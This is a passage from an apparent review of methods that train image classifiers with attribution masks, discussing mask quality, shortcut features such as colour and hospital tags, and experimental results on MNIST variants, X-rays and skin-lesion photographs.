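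The experiments partly support the claim about mask quality. On each of four photograph collections, training with SAM's masks gave accuracy 0.1 to 2.7 points lower than training without masks. But on one of them, VOC2007, using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave 86.90% accuracy, nearly the same as the 86.91% from ALIGN's learned masks. ALIGN beat the brightness masks more clearly on two of the other three.

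*From Attribution to Action* also trained on one collection and tested on another, for all 12 combinations. ALIGN raised the average accuracy from 64.6% to 65.9%. In the best case, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 96.6%, but in four of the 12 ALIGN did worse than ordinary training, once by almost 8 points. These results are too uneven to show that the masker reliably finds evidence that works everywhere.

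### Evidence outside the region and shortcuts inside it

Whether water is good evidence for a duck depends on where people will use the model. For a camera fixed above a lake, a distant dark shape on the water probably is a duck or something like it, and ignoring the water would discard useful information. For photographs from farms and parks, relying on water would cause mistakes. No mask can be right for both uses, so premise 4 can't be checked by looking at the picture alone.

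Some evidence has no obvious region. A chest X-ray is healthy, for example, because nothing is wrong anywhere in it. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues handle this by training the model to predict no abnormality in every grid cell, but most heatmap losses have no sensible target region for such an image.

The opposite problem is a shortcut inside the marked region. *Learning to Look* includes a clear test of this with Colored MNIST, in which every digit has its own colour in the training images and the colours are reversed in the test. These are the percentages correct:

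| Training | Decoy MNIST (shortcut in the corner) | Colored MNIST (shortcut on the digit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8 | 0.1 |
| Right-reasons loss | 99.0 | 0.1 |
| *Learning to Look* | 96.2 | 64.9 |

The right-reasons loss almost solved the first task but did not help with the second. It penalises gradients outside the digit, but in the second task the colour is on the digit, so a network that relies only on colour can still have a perfect heatmap.

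*Learning to Look* did much better on Colored MNIST by replacing the mask with a thin band around the digit's edge, to favour shape over colour. It isn't obvious why this worked, because the pixels along the edge are coloured too. Perhaps the first 11 passes, which trained only the heatmap, made the network build edge detectors before anything in training encouraged it to learn colours. Choosing that mask required knowing that colour was the shortcut, and the network still got about a third of the answers wrong.

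Texture and scanner noise raise the same difficulty. If one hospital's scanner leaves a faint grain over the whole X-ray, the grain covers the tumour too. A mask can mark where the network should look, but not which property of those pixels it should use. Question-answering models have a related problem, since a correctly marked region doesn't help if the object detector has described it wrongly. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that location doesn't always separate good evidence from bad.

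Experts can also disagree about the outline. Suppose two radiologists draw boxes of equal size around a hazy patch in a lung, and half of each box overlaps the other. The shared area is half a box and the combined area is one and a half, so a heatmap that matches one radiologist's box perfectly would have an IoU of only 1/3 with the other's. Averaging the marks into a soft mask would preserve the disagreement, but the network would still have to match a compromise that neither radiologist drew.

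### Ruling out a known shortcut

Most of these objections are to the claim that a mask shows the right evidence. Identifying wrong evidence is much easier. For example, people can tell that a hospital tag isn't evidence of arthritis without agreeing on which part of the knee is. In Koebler and colleagues' test, GPT-4o couldn't judge which parts of the knee mattered, but it could recognise the tags, and this was enough for the 16-point gain. The corrections covered only 256 images, and people only had to write a short description of each class.

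Another option, discarding training images until tags were equally common in every group, helped the worst group even more, but it lowered overall accuracy and required someone to record which images had tags. If the tag's position is known, software can also paint over it or replace it with random content. This changes the input and doesn't depend on a heatmap. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining such changes with a gradient penalty. Editing the image and training the heatmap require the same mask, so marking the tag is useful for both.

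Deciding how much of the image to rule out is harder. In the knee images, GPT-4o flagged only the tags, so the network can still use any shortcut that nobody has noticed. In photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcut was a coloured bandage, it flagged everything except the lesion. This can also rule out unlisted shortcuts, such as shadows and reflections, but it would also rule out any surrounding skin that a dermatologist might want to compare with the lesion.
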